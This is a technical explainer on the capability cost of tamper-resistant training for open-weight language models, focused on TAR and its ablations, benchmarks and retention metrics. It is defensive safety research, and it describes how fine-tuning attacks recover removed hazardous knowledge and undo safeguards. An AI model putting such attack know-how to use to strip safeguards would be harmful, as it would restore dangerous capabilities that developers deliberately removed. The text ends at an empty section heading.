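# General capability loss in language models trained for tamper resistance

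## Tamper-resistant training and how its cost in capability is measured

Anyone can download an open-weight model and change its weights, the numbers that are learned in training and determine the model's output. Tamper-resistant training is a family of methods that a developer applies to such a model before release, so that other people cannot easily fine-tune harmful knowledge or behaviour back into it. These methods often make the model worse at ordinary tasks, such as exam questions or arithmetic problems, even before anyone has attacked it. General capability loss is the resulting drop in scores from the undefended model to the defended one. Published figures range from almost no loss to the loss of most of the score, partly because different tests are used.

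### What a defender can do before release

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, monitor for misuse and withdraw a faulty version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a company loses these controls when it releases the weights, because anyone who has them can run the model without the filters and nobody can recall the copies. In April 2025 OpenAI reverted an update of its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million monthly downloads when Casper and colleagues wrote.

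The safeguard therefore has to be built into the weights themselves. Usually it is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, or knowledge removal (often called unlearning), which tries to remove the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. Fine-tuning can undo both. It continues the model's training on a fairly small set of new examples, adjusting the weights at each step to make the example text more likely. An attacker supplies examples of harmful questions with helpful answers, or documents on the forbidden subject, and a few dozen steps are often enough. According to earlier work that *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) builds on, one reason is that ordinary safety training suppresses harmful abilities without removing them, so the attacker has little to rebuild.

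Tampering means changing a released model's weights or activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text) to remove a safeguard. A developer can prepare by filtering dangerous material out of the training data or by training the finished model to resist tampering. Staged release also helps, since the developer can watch how early users behave before releasing the weights.

No known method makes a safeguard permanent. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make the attack laborious. Papers that propose defences often report resistance to thousands of fine-tuning examples or more, but independent teams have confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at most. The defences that resist fine-tuning for a while tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

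### The attacker, and a model made of noise

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduces TAR (tampering attack resistance), a defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. In the paper's threat model, the defender releases a model with a built-in safeguard and cannot change it afterwards. The attacker then has unrestricted access to the weights but a limited compute budget, for instance 500 fine-tuning steps. This budget must be far below the compute needed to train the model from scratch, because an attacker with that much compute could simply train a model without safeguards. The threat model excludes attacks that rely on cleverly worded prompts.

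Researchers evaluate tamper-resistant training with two scores, one for safety and one for capability. A safeguard is tamper-resistant if the safety score stays high after a broad range of strong attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that a defender could meet this definition by overwriting every weight with random noise, because it does not require the model to be useful. No practical amount of fine-tuning would then recover weapons knowledge, but the model would be useless for everything else too, so a resistance score is meaningful only alongside a capability score.

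Even this extreme case depends on how safety is scored. As a control, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned a randomly initialised network on 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs. An automatic classifier rated the harmfulness of its output between 0.82 and 0.86 on a scale up to 1, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for a real chat model after the same attacks. The random network had learned to mimic harmful text from the dataset, but it could hardly have helped anyone do harm, and it would presumably have done no better than guessing on a test of knowledge.

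### Stability and the other immunization conditions

Rosati and colleagues developed representation noising (RepNoise), a defence that pushes the model's internal activations on harmful text towards random noise. They judge defences by four "immunization conditions", which come from an earlier paper by Rosati and co-authors:

- *Resistance*: an attacker should need as many training steps as possible before the model's harmfulness passes a threshold that the defender has set.
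- *Stability*: before any attack, the defended model should perform about as well as the undefended one on harmless tasks.
- *Generalization*: the defence should hold against harmful examples that the defender did not use in training.
- *Trainability*: other people should still be able to fine-tune the model on harmless data, in about as many steps as the undefended model needs and with about the same result.

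Stability is the condition at issue here. In symbols it reads

f(M[t=0], D_ref) ≈ f(M*[t=0], D_ref),

where M is the undefended model, M* the defended one, t the number of attack steps so far, D_ref a harmless reference task and f a measure of performance on it. General capability loss is the gap between the two sides. The condition sets no limit on that gap, and it leaves f and D_ref to whoever runs the evaluation, so a defence can pass on one task and fail badly on another.

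A model's general capability is easy to confuse with its trainability, or how well it learns new tasks through fine-tuning. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench*, a toolkit for attacking and comparing defended models, that the developers of a defence named T-Vaccine measured harmless performance only on downstream tasks after fine-tuning. A model could score well on this measure and still be able to do very little when it is released.

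### Four tests and what they miss

Most of the evidence on capability loss comes from a few standard tests. The defender wants the model to do badly on one set of data or questions, called the forget set, and to keep its performance unchanged on another, called the retain set. The forget set usually comes from WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), and the retain set from the other three tests in the table.

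| Test | What the model has to do | Score from blind guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Pick one of four options in exam questions from 57 subjects | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | Pick one of up to ten options in harder exam questions | A little over 10% |
| MT-Bench | Answer open questions over several turns; another language model grades the answers from 1 to 10 | None; the lowest mark is 1 |
| WMDP | Pick one of four options in 3,668 expert questions on biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity | 25% |

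Evaluators usually score MMLU by comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D and taking the highest as its answer. The model doesn't have to write anything, so it can score well even if it can't write a usable paragraph, and MMLU alone can understate the loss of capability. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a clear case in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. After TAR training against biological weapons knowledge, a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model fell from 65.7% to 55.0% on MMLU. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that require a written solution, it fell from 74.4% to 4.8% because much of what it wrote was nonsense.

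Other kinds of damage show a similar pattern. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models with random noise, deleted parts and several compression methods, then tested them on the same questions in different formats. Under random damage, scores for writing out the bare answer fell about 1.5 times as fast as scores for choosing among candidates, and scores for writing the answer inside a short code template fell 2.5 times as fast. None of these models had been trained for tamper resistance, so the parallel is only suggestive. The gap between choosing and bare writing also shrank under a stricter analysis and held in five of the eight models.

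In Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the model writes its answer to each MMLU-Pro question and a program looks for the letter, so the score depends partly on format. Their TAR-defended model gave no letter in 22% of its responses and often wrote out the text of an option instead, which the program marked wrong. A score below 10% is worse than guessing and suggests that the model has stopped answering in the required form, whatever knowledge it retains. The team used 560 of the questions, so sampling error alone is about two percentage points. When MMLU-Pro scores dropped by 10% or more, scores for conversation, instruction-following, mathematics and coding dropped by an equally large amount in 79 to 89% of cases. MMLU-Pro is therefore a fair proxy for those scores, but these figures describe models under attack, and a defence may damage different capabilities.

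MT-Bench detects broken prose that MMLU misses, but its scores depend on the grader. Tamirisa and colleagues reported 8.1 for the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, while Qi and colleagues reported 6.8 for the same model. Because scores can differ by 1.3 points without any defence, a drop in MT-Bench is informative only when one team has scored the defended and undefended models with the same judge. MT-Bench also tests few specialised facts, so a model could lose most of its knowledge of organic chemistry and keep its score.

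WMDP tests expert knowledge closely related to weapons instructions, but not the instructions themselves, on the reasoning that a model without that knowledge will also lack the instructions. Scores can depend heavily on the wording around the question. Using the standard procedure, Qi and colleagues found that an early TAR model scored at about the guessing level on the biosecurity questions. When they put the same questions in the model's normal chat format, let it answer freely and had people read the replies, accuracy rose above 45%, which showed that the standard procedure had missed knowledge the model had.

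Using WMDP and MMLU together can be misleading. Both are four-option tests that evaluators tend to score in the same way, so a model that has lost the ability to handle multiple choice will score 25% on each, which on WMDP looks like a perfect safeguard.

### Retention above chance

Raw percentages understate losses on tests that a model can partly pass by luck. A simple correction is to ask what share of the undefended model's above-guessing accuracy the defended model keeps:

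retention above chance = (defended − chance) / (undefended − chance)

Guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, so a model whose accuracy falls from 65% to 55% goes from 40 points above chance to 30. Its retention is 30/40, or 75%, whereas dividing the raw scores gives 85%. The effect of a ten-point fall on retention depends on the chance score and the starting accuracy. Retention is 82% if accuracy falls from 65% to 55% on a test where guessing scores 10%, and zero if it falls from 35% to 25% on a four-option test. By this measure, the TAR model that Qi and colleagues tested kept 74% on MMLU and 6% on the arithmetic problems, where guessing scores almost nothing.

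Wang and Bagci use the same formula, and they checked how much it matters by recalculating 13 published rankings of which abilities decline most when a model is damaged. In nine of them, the differences between abilities shrank, vanished or reversed after they corrected for chance or compared abilities within a single answer format.

The correction assumes that a model with no knowledge guesses evenly, but a damaged model may instead give the same answer to every question. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a heavily compressed model that got strong raw scores on three classification tests while returning a constant label. The paper therefore counts an ability as present only if accuracy clearly beats both random guessing and always choosing the most common answer, and if accuracy averaged over the answer classes also clearly beats chance. On written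 tests, a model that stops producing valid answers can score below chance, which makes its retention negative. The formula has no natural meaning for MT-Bench, so the plain difference in scores must be used instead.

### TamperTest: charging the defence for its loss

Retention says nothing about safety, so a comparison of defences needs some way to weigh the two. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, multiply them. They fine-tune a model on harmful data for 500 steps and examine it every 100. At each examination,

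score(t) = safety(t) × capability(t),

where safety is one minus accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, and capability is mean accuracy on MMLU and two other question-answering tests, TruthfulQA and ARC. They then integrate the score over the whole attack. The published totals lie between 0 and 1, so the result is in effect an average. A product punishes a very low value on either side more than a mean would, and a defender who gains safety by wrecking the model should end up with a poor total.

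TAR came last of eleven models, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text. The undefended baseline, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, scored 0.316, although TAR was built from the slightly older Llama 3. Over the attack, TAR's safety averaged 0.917 and its capability 0.144. Safety of 0.917 implies about 8% accuracy on questions where guessing would score 25%, so the attacked model was probably failing to return a valid option much of the time, and the metric counted those failures as safety.

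The score also uses raw accuracy, which weakens the penalty it was designed to impose. Suppose all the tests have four options. A model that only guesses has a safety of 0.75, a capability of 0.25 and a score of 0.19. An undefended model that gets 70% on WMDP and 65% on the general tests has a safety of 0.30 and almost the same score, 0.195. If the score used retention above chance instead of raw capability, the guessing model would score zero, as it should.

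The integral covers the whole attack, and fine-tuning can also damage a model, so a low total combines capability lost to the defence with capability lost to the attack. Only the score at step 0, before the attack begins, isolates general capability loss. When Hossain and colleagues search for the strongest attack, they consider only attacks that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10%. They compare the attacked model with the same model before the attack, so this comparison doesn't measure capability already lost to the defence, which needs to be reported separately.

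### Two candidate causes

Suppose a defended model has kept 75% of its above-chance accuracy. The missing quarter could have gone in two quite different ways.

Collateral damage is the loss of wanted abilities because they share knowledge or internal representations with the abilities the defence targets. A model that no longer understands how viruses adapt in cell culture may also teach virology poorly. Casper and colleagues mention that offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity are closely intertwined. If collateral damage is the main cause of capability loss, better engineering can reduce the loss but not eliminate it.

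Optimisation damage is capability loss that the training process causes, whatever the target. It may come from poor training data, badly chosen settings, or conflicting gradients, where the weight changes that increase resistance undo those that preserve ability. This loss need not be related to the dangerous subject, and a more careful training run might avoid it.

Both can occur in one model, and a single average score cannot separate them, but comparing losses across subjects can help. Collateral damage should be greatest in subjects closest to the target. A defence against biological weapons knowledge, for example, should harm biology more than law, and arithmetic hardly at all. Qi and colleagues wrote 100 harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and found that the later of two TAR models often answered them with gibberish. That fits collateral damage, but the same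 model's collapse in arithmetic does not.

Two things can spoil this comparison. First, Tamirisa and colleagues leave the MMLU subjects related to the target out of their retain set. This is reasonable for a defender who expects to lose those subjects, but it removes the scores that would show the most collateral damage. Second, untargeted damage is also uneven. Wang and Bagci found that random noise and compression destroy facts with rare answers before facts with common ones, and tasks the model barely got right before tasks it got right securely. Expert virology contains many rare facts and might be lost early under any kind of damage, so the fair comparison is with a subject that is equally obscure but far from the target.

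A control model gives more direct evidence. It is trained from the same starting model on the same data, but in the ordinary way, without the defence. If the control loses as much capability, the defence's special procedure cannot be the cause, and the data or the basic settings probably are. Hossain and colleagues ran such a control for CTRL, a defence that works by rewriting training data, and the control collapsed too. If the control keeps its capability, the data are not the cause, but the loss might still come from either overlap with the target or conflicting gradients that only the defence introduces. Applying the same defence to a harmless, unrelated target would help distinguish these two causes.

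The last test changes only the training settings, such as the learning rate or the number of steps, and keeps the target and the data the same. Any ability that comes back was separable from the target, provided that resistance does not fall at the same time. This condition is needed because a weaker defence usually does less harm both to abilities that are separable from the target and to those that are not. A run that recovers ten points on MMLU is therefore inconclusive if the attacker also recovers the weapons knowledge.

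## TAR for hazardous knowledge: the measured loss

The capability loss from TAR is unusually well documented. Its developers published two sets of results for hazardous knowledge, first in a 2024 preprint and then at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and an outside team tested the biosecurity model behind each set. In the conference version, TAR lowered MMLU scores by an average of 10.6 points over three target subjects. Almost every stage of the training could have contributed to that loss, including the first, which only prepares the model for the rest.

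### Random Mapping

TAR starts from a finished chat model, in these experiments Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and gives it an initial safeguard that need not resist tampering. For hazardous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues designed one called Random Mapping. It assigns a fixed random vector to every token (a word or piece of a word) and trains the model until its activations on forget-set text line up with those vectors. The loss to minimise is

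E[1 − |cos(h_θ(x), r(x))|] + L_LM(θ; D_retain).

Here θ stands for the weights, h_θ(x) for the activations in every layer when the model reads a forget-set passage x, and r(x) for the random vectors of the tokens in x. E is an average over passages. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. L_LM is the ordinary language-model training loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the actual next word. Training on the retain set, D_retain, with this loss is meant to keep the model fluent on everything else.

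A token's random vector is the same wherever the token occurs. An activation that matched it would therefore hold no information about the surrounding words, and the model could not use context to predict what follows.

The choice of forget set matters a great deal. For biosecurity, the team took biology-related passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and had another language model label each one as cellular biology or not. The 7,558 passages labeled as cellular biology went into the forget set, along with a synthetic biology dataset, and the other 42,426 went into the retain set. Most of the forget set is therefore ordinary biology with no particular connection to weapons, and a model that forgot it would be worse at a good deal of harmless science. A narrower forget set might avoid some of this collateral damage.

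The retain set is also odd. For all three target subjects, it mixes the leftover biology passages with Magpie-Align, a collection of instructions and model-written answers. The model's knowledge of law, history and economics is therefore protected mainly by Magpie-Align.

### Training against simulated attacks

The adversarial stage follows. It consists of 750 rounds, or outer steps, and each round has five parts:

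1. The training program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. This is the inner loop.
2. At several points along the attack, it measures how sure the copy is of its predictions on forget-set text that the simulated attacker has not used.
3. It calculates a weight change that would make the attacked copy less sure.
4. It calculates a second weight change that would preserve the unattacked model's behaviour on retain-set text.
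5. It combines the two changes, applies the result to the original weights and discards the copy.

A full run contains 48,000 simulated attack steps. Measuring at several points along a 64-step attack saves some computation, because each point also serves as the end of a shorter attack. The training still took eight large graphics processors for a modestly sized model.

The biosecurity run uses six simulated attackers, which combine three kinds of training text with two learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each weight change). One kind of text starts with harmless passages and switches to biology partway through. The team added it after a similar attack broke an earlier version of the defence. The chemical security run uses nine attackers, and the cybersecurity run uses four. Real attacks can run much longer than 64 steps, but when the team compared inner loops of 8, 16, 32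 and 64 steps, the longer loops produced models that resisted attacks for longer.

In symbols, the defender looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain).

- attack(θ) is the set of weights that a simulated attack produces when it starts from θ, and E now averages over the simulated attacks.
- D_TR is the held-out forget-set text, and D_retain is the retain set.
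- L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model is unsure about forget-set text.
- L_retain, the retain loss, is low when the unattacked model still behaves as it should on harmless text.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set the balance between the two losses. Their values here are 4 and 1; a lower λ_TR costs less capability and gives less resistance.

Both losses train the same model weights, so a change that lowers one may raise the other. The objective handles such conflicts only by weighting the two losses, and it gives more weight to resistance.

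### Entropy instead of error

The simplest tamper-resistance loss would be the attacker's loss with the sign reversed, which rewards the defender when the attacker predicts badly. Earlier work on smaller models used this approach. Tamirisa and colleagues found that maximising the attacker's loss can make training diverge, because the loss has no upper limit. Even when they capped it, the defended model produced a huge loss only in the first few attack steps, and then the attacker recovered.

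TAR maximises entropy instead. If p_v is the probability that the model gives to token v as the next one, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −Σ_v p_v log p_v,

and L_TR is −H, averaged over the text. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and highest when it considers every token equally likely. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so the ceiling is log(128,256), about 11.76. A confidently wrong model earns the defender nothing under this measure. In training runs with the entropy loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed along the whole 64-step path.

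This target is demanding because the model must predict the next word of a biology passage no better than chance, even after someone has trained it on biology passages. Much of what helps to predict that word is grammar and common vocabulary, which every other subject also needs. The retain loss has to preserve this shared ability on harmless text while the entropy term penalizes it on biological text.

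### A shortcut in the gradient

To improve the starting weights, the training program needs to know how a small change in θ would affect the loss after the attack. Write the attacked weights as θ′ = θ + d(θ), where d(θ) is the total movement over the 64 steps. By the chain rule,

∇_θ L_TR(θ′) = (I + ∂d/∂θ)ᵀ ∇_θ′ L_TR(θ′) ≈ ∇_θ′ L_TR(θ′).

The matrix ∂d/∂θ describes how the attack's path would change if it started from different weights. Calculating it would mean differentiating through every fine-tuning step, which is impractical for a model with eight billion weights. In the derivation by Qi and colleagues, TAR drops this matrix and keeps only the identity I. TAR therefore finds the change that would confuse the attacked model and applies the same change to the unattacked one.

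A toy case shows how inaccurate this approximation can be. Suppose a model has one weight, and each attack step moves it 5% of the remaining distance towards the attacker's preferred value. After 64 steps, only 0.95^64, or about 4%, of any change the defender made at the start remains. The approximation assumes that all of it remains, so it gets the sign of the benefit right but makes the benefit about 27 times too large.

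In a real model, the attack affects some combinations of weights strongly and others hardly at all, so the size of the error varies. Where the approximation overstates the benefit, training may move weights a long way and reduce capability while adding little resistance. That would be optimisation damage in the strict sense, but it remains a conjecture because calculating the exact gradient for comparison takes too much compute.

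### The retain loss

The retain loss has two terms:

L_retain(θ) = E[L_LM(θ, x) + ‖h_θ(x) − h_ref(x)‖²],

where x is now a passage from the retain set. The first term is next-token prediction again. The second penalises the squared distance between the model's current activations and those of a frozen reference model. A model can continue to predict words well while its internal workings drift, and the penalty discourages such drift.

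The paper is inconsistent about which reference model the penalty uses. The equation in the text uses the model after Random Mapping, while the pseudocode uses the original weights. Using the original weights would help repair any harm that Random Mapping did to activations on ordinary text, whereas using the later model would preserve that harm through the adversarial stage.

### Losses in three subjects

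In the conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues trained three models, each against a different kind of hazardous knowledge, and attacked each model in up to 26 ways. The MMLU figures below exclude subjects related to each target, so the undefended model's score varies. The last three columns give accuracy on the matching WMDP questions, where the defender wants 25%.

| Target | MMLU, undefended | MMLU, TAR | Retention above chance | WMDP, undefended | WMDP, TAR before attack | WMDP, TAR after attack (mean) |
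|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70% | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemical security | 68.2 | 56.5 | 73% | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Cybersecurity | 68.2 | 60.7 | 83% | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

The defended models lost 12.6, 11.7 and 7.5 points, which on average is about a quarter of their accuracy above random guessing. In the preprint, where the average loss was slightly larger, the team called the result a "modest trade-off" and compared it to the accuracy image classifiers lose when trained to withstand manipulated pictures.

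The team had set these subjects apart as unrelated to the target, so overlapping knowledge can hardly explain why the biosecurity model lost 30% of its above-chance accuracy. The overlap could be in representations that many subjects share, but then it has little to do with biosecurity in particular.

Another possible explanation for the order of the three losses is that removing more knowledge causes a larger loss. The undefended model scored 45 points above guessing on the biosecurity questions and only about 22 points above on the other two sets. Chemical security and cybersecurity don't fit this explanation well, since their starting scores are almost equal but their losses differ by four points.

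### Four cheaper methods

The same table includes four ordinary knowledge-removal methods, none of which simulates an attack. RMU pushes activations on forget-set text towards random vectors, much as Random Mapping does. LLMU trains the model to predict forget-set text badly. Min Posterior lowers the probability of each correct next token. Max Entropy, like TAR's tamper-resistance loss, aims to spread probability evenly over all tokens, but it applies this to the model itself rather than to an attacked copy. The figures below are for biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity, in that order.

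| Method | MMLU points lost | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1.5 / 0.6 / 1.4 | 31.2 / 27.5 / 29.5 | 64.9 / 46.0 / 42.2 |
| LLMU | 1.8 / 1.2 / 2.1 | 29.9 / 30.1 / 27.6 | 61.3 / 44.3 / 41.3 |
| Max Entropy | 2.3 / 0.7 / 1.7 | 33.2 / 50.0 / 28.7 | 65.8 / 45.7 / 41.7 |
| Min Posterior | 1.7 / 1.4 / 1.6 | 50.4 / 49.5 / 41.8 | 66.0 / 47.5 / 41.9 |
| TAR | 12.6 / 11.7 / 7.5 | 28.1 / 28.4 / 23.6 | 35.2 / 27.1 / 28.6 |

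The four methods cost between 0.6 and 2.3 points, with an average of 1.5. TAR cost seven times as much.

Some of these losses are small because the method did little to lower scores on hazardous knowledge. Min Posterior still scored 50.4% on the biosecurity questions before any attack, and both it and Max Entropy scored slightly higher than the undefended model on chemical security. RMU and LLMU are better comparisons because they brought all three WMDP scores to within seven points of guessing. Neither lost more than 2.1 points on MMLU.

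Fine-tuning then brought most of the knowledge back in the RMU model, which regained 88% of the undefended model's above-guessing accuracy on biosecurity. The TAR model was at 22% after attack. In one attack the preprint reports, the attacker's loss on the LLMU model fell within 20 steps into the range where knowledge tends to return. The same attack ran for 1,000 steps against the TAR model without bringing the loss below 7.

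TAR protects less well in the worst case than on average. When Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on the newer biosecurity model with different random seeds, the most successful run of each raised its score on the WMDP questions above 60%, close to the undefended score. TAR therefore lowers MMLU by 12.6 points and makes attacks fail more often, but an attacker who can try several times may not be much worse off.

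Methods that cause little general loss give mixed evidence about the cause of TAR's loss. RMU shows that a model can stop answering biosecurity questions and lose hardly anything elsewhere, so poor WMDP scores don't by themselves require a large general loss. But RMU appears to hide the knowledge more than remove it, since fine-tuning restores it so readily. Removing the knowledge might do far more damage to general capability. TAR is weak evidence for that possibility because, although it caused a larger general loss than RMU, fine-tuning also restored the knowledge in Qi and colleagues' tests, even when they used only retain-set text.

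Max Entropy is the most interesting of the four because it shares TAR's target, evenly spread predictions on biology text. Max Entropy lowered the score by 2.3 points. TAR, which trained for the same target after a simulated attack, on a model that had also gone through Random Mapping, lowered it by 12.6. The two runs also differed in retain data, learning rate and number of steps, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the simulated attacks.

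The preprint also has results for two older defences that train against simulated fine-tuning, which Tamirisa and colleagues adapted to language models. MLAC-AR, which reverses the attacker's loss, scored 49.1, 47.8 and 36.0 on the three MMLU retain sets. SOPHON-AR scored 27.2, 23.3 and 24.4, which is close to guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues, who also developed the rival method, report that they tuned SOPHON-AR heavily and still could not get a usable model. This suggests that such training is hard to keep stable, whatever knowledge it targets.

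### Contaminated retain data

On 14 October 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues posted a notice in the project's code repository, *Official Repository for "Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs"*, saying that they had found and fixed contamination in the instruction-following part of the retain set and had trained a new biosecurity model, TAR-Bio-v2. Qi and colleagues explain that the retain set had contained many biology-related items. One half of the training objective was therefore scrambling biology knowledge while the other half preserved it. This probably explains why the first model could still answer biosecurity questions in its normal chat format.

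In Qi and colleagues' standard test, the first model scored 24.0% on WMDP's biosecurity questions and the second scored 28.1%. These scores exactly match those in the preprint and the conference paper, respectively, so the two papers' results give a before-and-after comparison of the cleaning.

| Target | MMLU points lost, preprint | MMLU points lost, conference version | Retention above chance, preprint → conference |
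|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 12.4 | 12.6 | 71% → 70% |
| Chemical security | 10.3 | 11.7 | 76% → 73% |
| Cybersecurity | 12.4 | 7.5 | 71% → 83% |
| Average | 11.7 | 10.6 | 73% → 75% |

Cleaning the data did not reduce the capability loss from the biosecurity defence by this measure. The 0.2-point difference is well within the noise of a test with about 14,000 questions. The loss from the chemical defence increased slightly, and the whole improvement in the average comes from cybersecurity.

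The new cybersecurity model scored almost five points higher on MMLU than the first, without becoming less resistant. Its accuracy after attack was 28.6%, compared with 29.5% for the first model. The new attacks were at least as strong as the preprint's, since they recovered 0.7 to 2.3 points more from each of the four ordinary methods. So almost five of the 12.4 points that the first model lost could be avoided without weakening resistance. This is the best evidence of optimisation damage in the three-subject results. It is unclear why removing biology from the retain data would help a model to forget cybersecurity and keep its other knowledge, and other settings may have changed between the two versions.

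In the preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues also fine-tuned the first biosecurity model on economics texts for 800 steps. Its score on MMLU's economics questions rose from 56.7% to 64.2%, while its WMDP score stayed at 24.0%. The same procedure raised the cybersecurity model's economics score by 5.4 points and its WMDP score by 1.2. The test was meant to show that people could still adapt a defended model, but it also suggests that some of the lost ability in economics was easy to restore without restoring the target knowledge. However, the undefended model might have gained from the same texts, and without that control it is unclear how much of the rise is recovery.

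Qi and colleagues tested both biosecurity models on a wider range of tasks, which gives a fuller answer about the cleaning than MMLU can:

| Test | Undefended | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |
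| TruthfulQA (truthful, informative answers) | 44.2 | 27.6 | 31.6 |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 6.8 | 5.6 | 5.3 |

MMLU and MT-Bench scores barely differ between the two models. Reasoning and programming scores, which had fallen almost to zero in the first model, recovered to around 40% of their original level in the second. Contradictory training data may well have caused the part of the loss that was recovered. Mathematics scores stayed close to zero, so most of the loss on written work has some other cause.

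Even these scores overstate the defended models' abilities, because Qi and colleagues ran each test with and without an invisible marker at the start of the text and reported the better result. With the marker, the second model's reasoning score drops from 24.9% to 0.2% and its programming score from 21.1% to zero, but its conversation score rises from 2.3 to 5.3. The undefended model's scores on these three tests hardly change. A user who chose the wrong format could therefore find the defended model useless for tasks where the reported scores suggest it is only impaired.

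The model's answers about harmless biology got worse after the cleaning. Qi and colleagues used another language model, GPT-2, to measure how improbable the answers to their 100 basic biology questions were; garbled text gets a high value. The undefended model's answers averaged 3.8, the first TAR model's 5.0 and the second's 16.4. The second model also had the highest value in each of the three other prompt formats they tried. The stray biology items had apparently limited the loss of ordinary biology, which made up most of the forget set.

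## Which part of TAR causes the loss, and how it grows with defence strength

TAR's biosecurity model lost 12.6 points on MMLU over two stages of training: Random Mapping, which scrambles activations on biology text, and the adversarial stage, which trains against simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues also ran ablations, training versions that skip a stage or give resistance less weight. Each stage reduced capability on its own, but when resistance had less weight, the adversarial stage recovered some of the capability lost in Random Mapping. The lower-weight version kept most of TAR's average resistance and lost well under half as much capability.

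### One stage at a time

The table gives the conference version's biosecurity results. The last column adds the preprint's post-attack scores, because one of them differs a great deal.

| Training | MMLU | Retention above chance | WMDP before attack | WMDP after attack (mean) | WMDP after attack, preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 100% | 70.5 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Random Mapping only | 59.7 | 82% | 27.3 | 61.6 | 59.4 |
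| Adversarial stage only | 62.5 | 89% | 47.3 | 35.5 | 46.9 |
| Both stages, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 89% | 29.3 | 39.9 | 40.8 |
| Both stages, λ_TR = 4 (full TAR) | 54.7 | 70% | 28.1 | 35.2 | 31.3 |

Each row appears to come from a single training run. The test is large enough to keep sampling error under half a point, but scores could easily differ by more than that between training runs.

Random Mapping is a preliminary step, but on its own it lowered general capability by 7.6 points. RMU, the ordinary knowledge-removal method most like it, lowered capability by 1.5 points, brought the WMDP score down to 31.2% and was about as easy for an attacker to reverse. A developer could therefore reach nearly the same starting point with about a fifth of the capability loss. Tamirisa and colleagues note that TAR can start from other safeguards, but every ablation with an initial safeguard uses Random Mapping,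 so the capability loss from TAR on top of RMU is unknown.

Narrow retain data may make the loss worse, but it doesn't seem to be enough to cause it. Random Mapping used leftover biology passages and chat instructions, while RMU's retain text came from Wikipedia, which covers every subject. But LLMU, Max Entropy and Min Posterior used only the biology passages, an even narrower set, and lost about two points each.

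Random Mapping's target is a more likely cause. The aim is to scramble the activations in every layer whenever the model reads about cells. But the model has to identify a passage's topic before it can treat that passage differently, and its first layers have little information about the topic, so some of the scrambling probably affects other text too.

### Why the two costs do not add

The adversarial stage alone caused a loss of 4.8 points. Adding the 7.6 from Random Mapping gives 12.4, which is close to the 12.6 lost with full TAR and equal to the loss in the preprint's model. The two stages may therefore do separate damage, with Random Mapping accounting for about three fifths of it.

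The model trained with λ_TR = 1 rules this out. It went through both stages and lost 4.8 points, 2.8 fewer than were lost with Random Mapping alone. Since Random Mapping comes first, the adversarial stage must have raised the score from about 59.7 to 62.5.

The repair probably comes from the retain loss, which trains the model on harmless text throughout the adversarial stage. At λ_TR = 1, the repair outweighs any new damage from the stage. At λ_TR = 4, the stage lowers the score by a net 5.0 points. If it also repaired 2.8 points at this setting, it did 7.8 points of new damage, and the neat sum is a coincidence.

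The paper is inconsistent about which model is the reference in the retain loss. The gain of 2.8 points is easier to explain if the reference was the original model rather than the model after Random Mapping, but next-word prediction alone could also have produced the gain.

A run with λ_TR = 0 would have shown whether retain-set training alone can reverse Random Mapping's damage in the second stage. If the score returned to 66, the damage would be easy to reverse. If it stopped at 62 or 63, much of the damage would be lasting, and the simulated attacks at λ_TR = 1 would have added almost nothing to it.

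In another ablation in the preprint, the team removed the activation penalty from the retain loss and left the next-word term. MMLU fell from 54.9% to 49.6%, and the mean WMDP score after attack rose from 31.3% to 38.7%. The penalty had therefore preserved 5.3 points of capability and strengthened resistance as well. The target was the same with and without the penalty, so the 5.3-point loss was optimisation damage, which the better retain loss prevented. Full TAR already includes the penalty, so this result doesn't directly explain the 12 points that it still loses, but it does show that a developer can sometimes strengthen resistance without losing capability.

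### What Random Mapping adds to the defence

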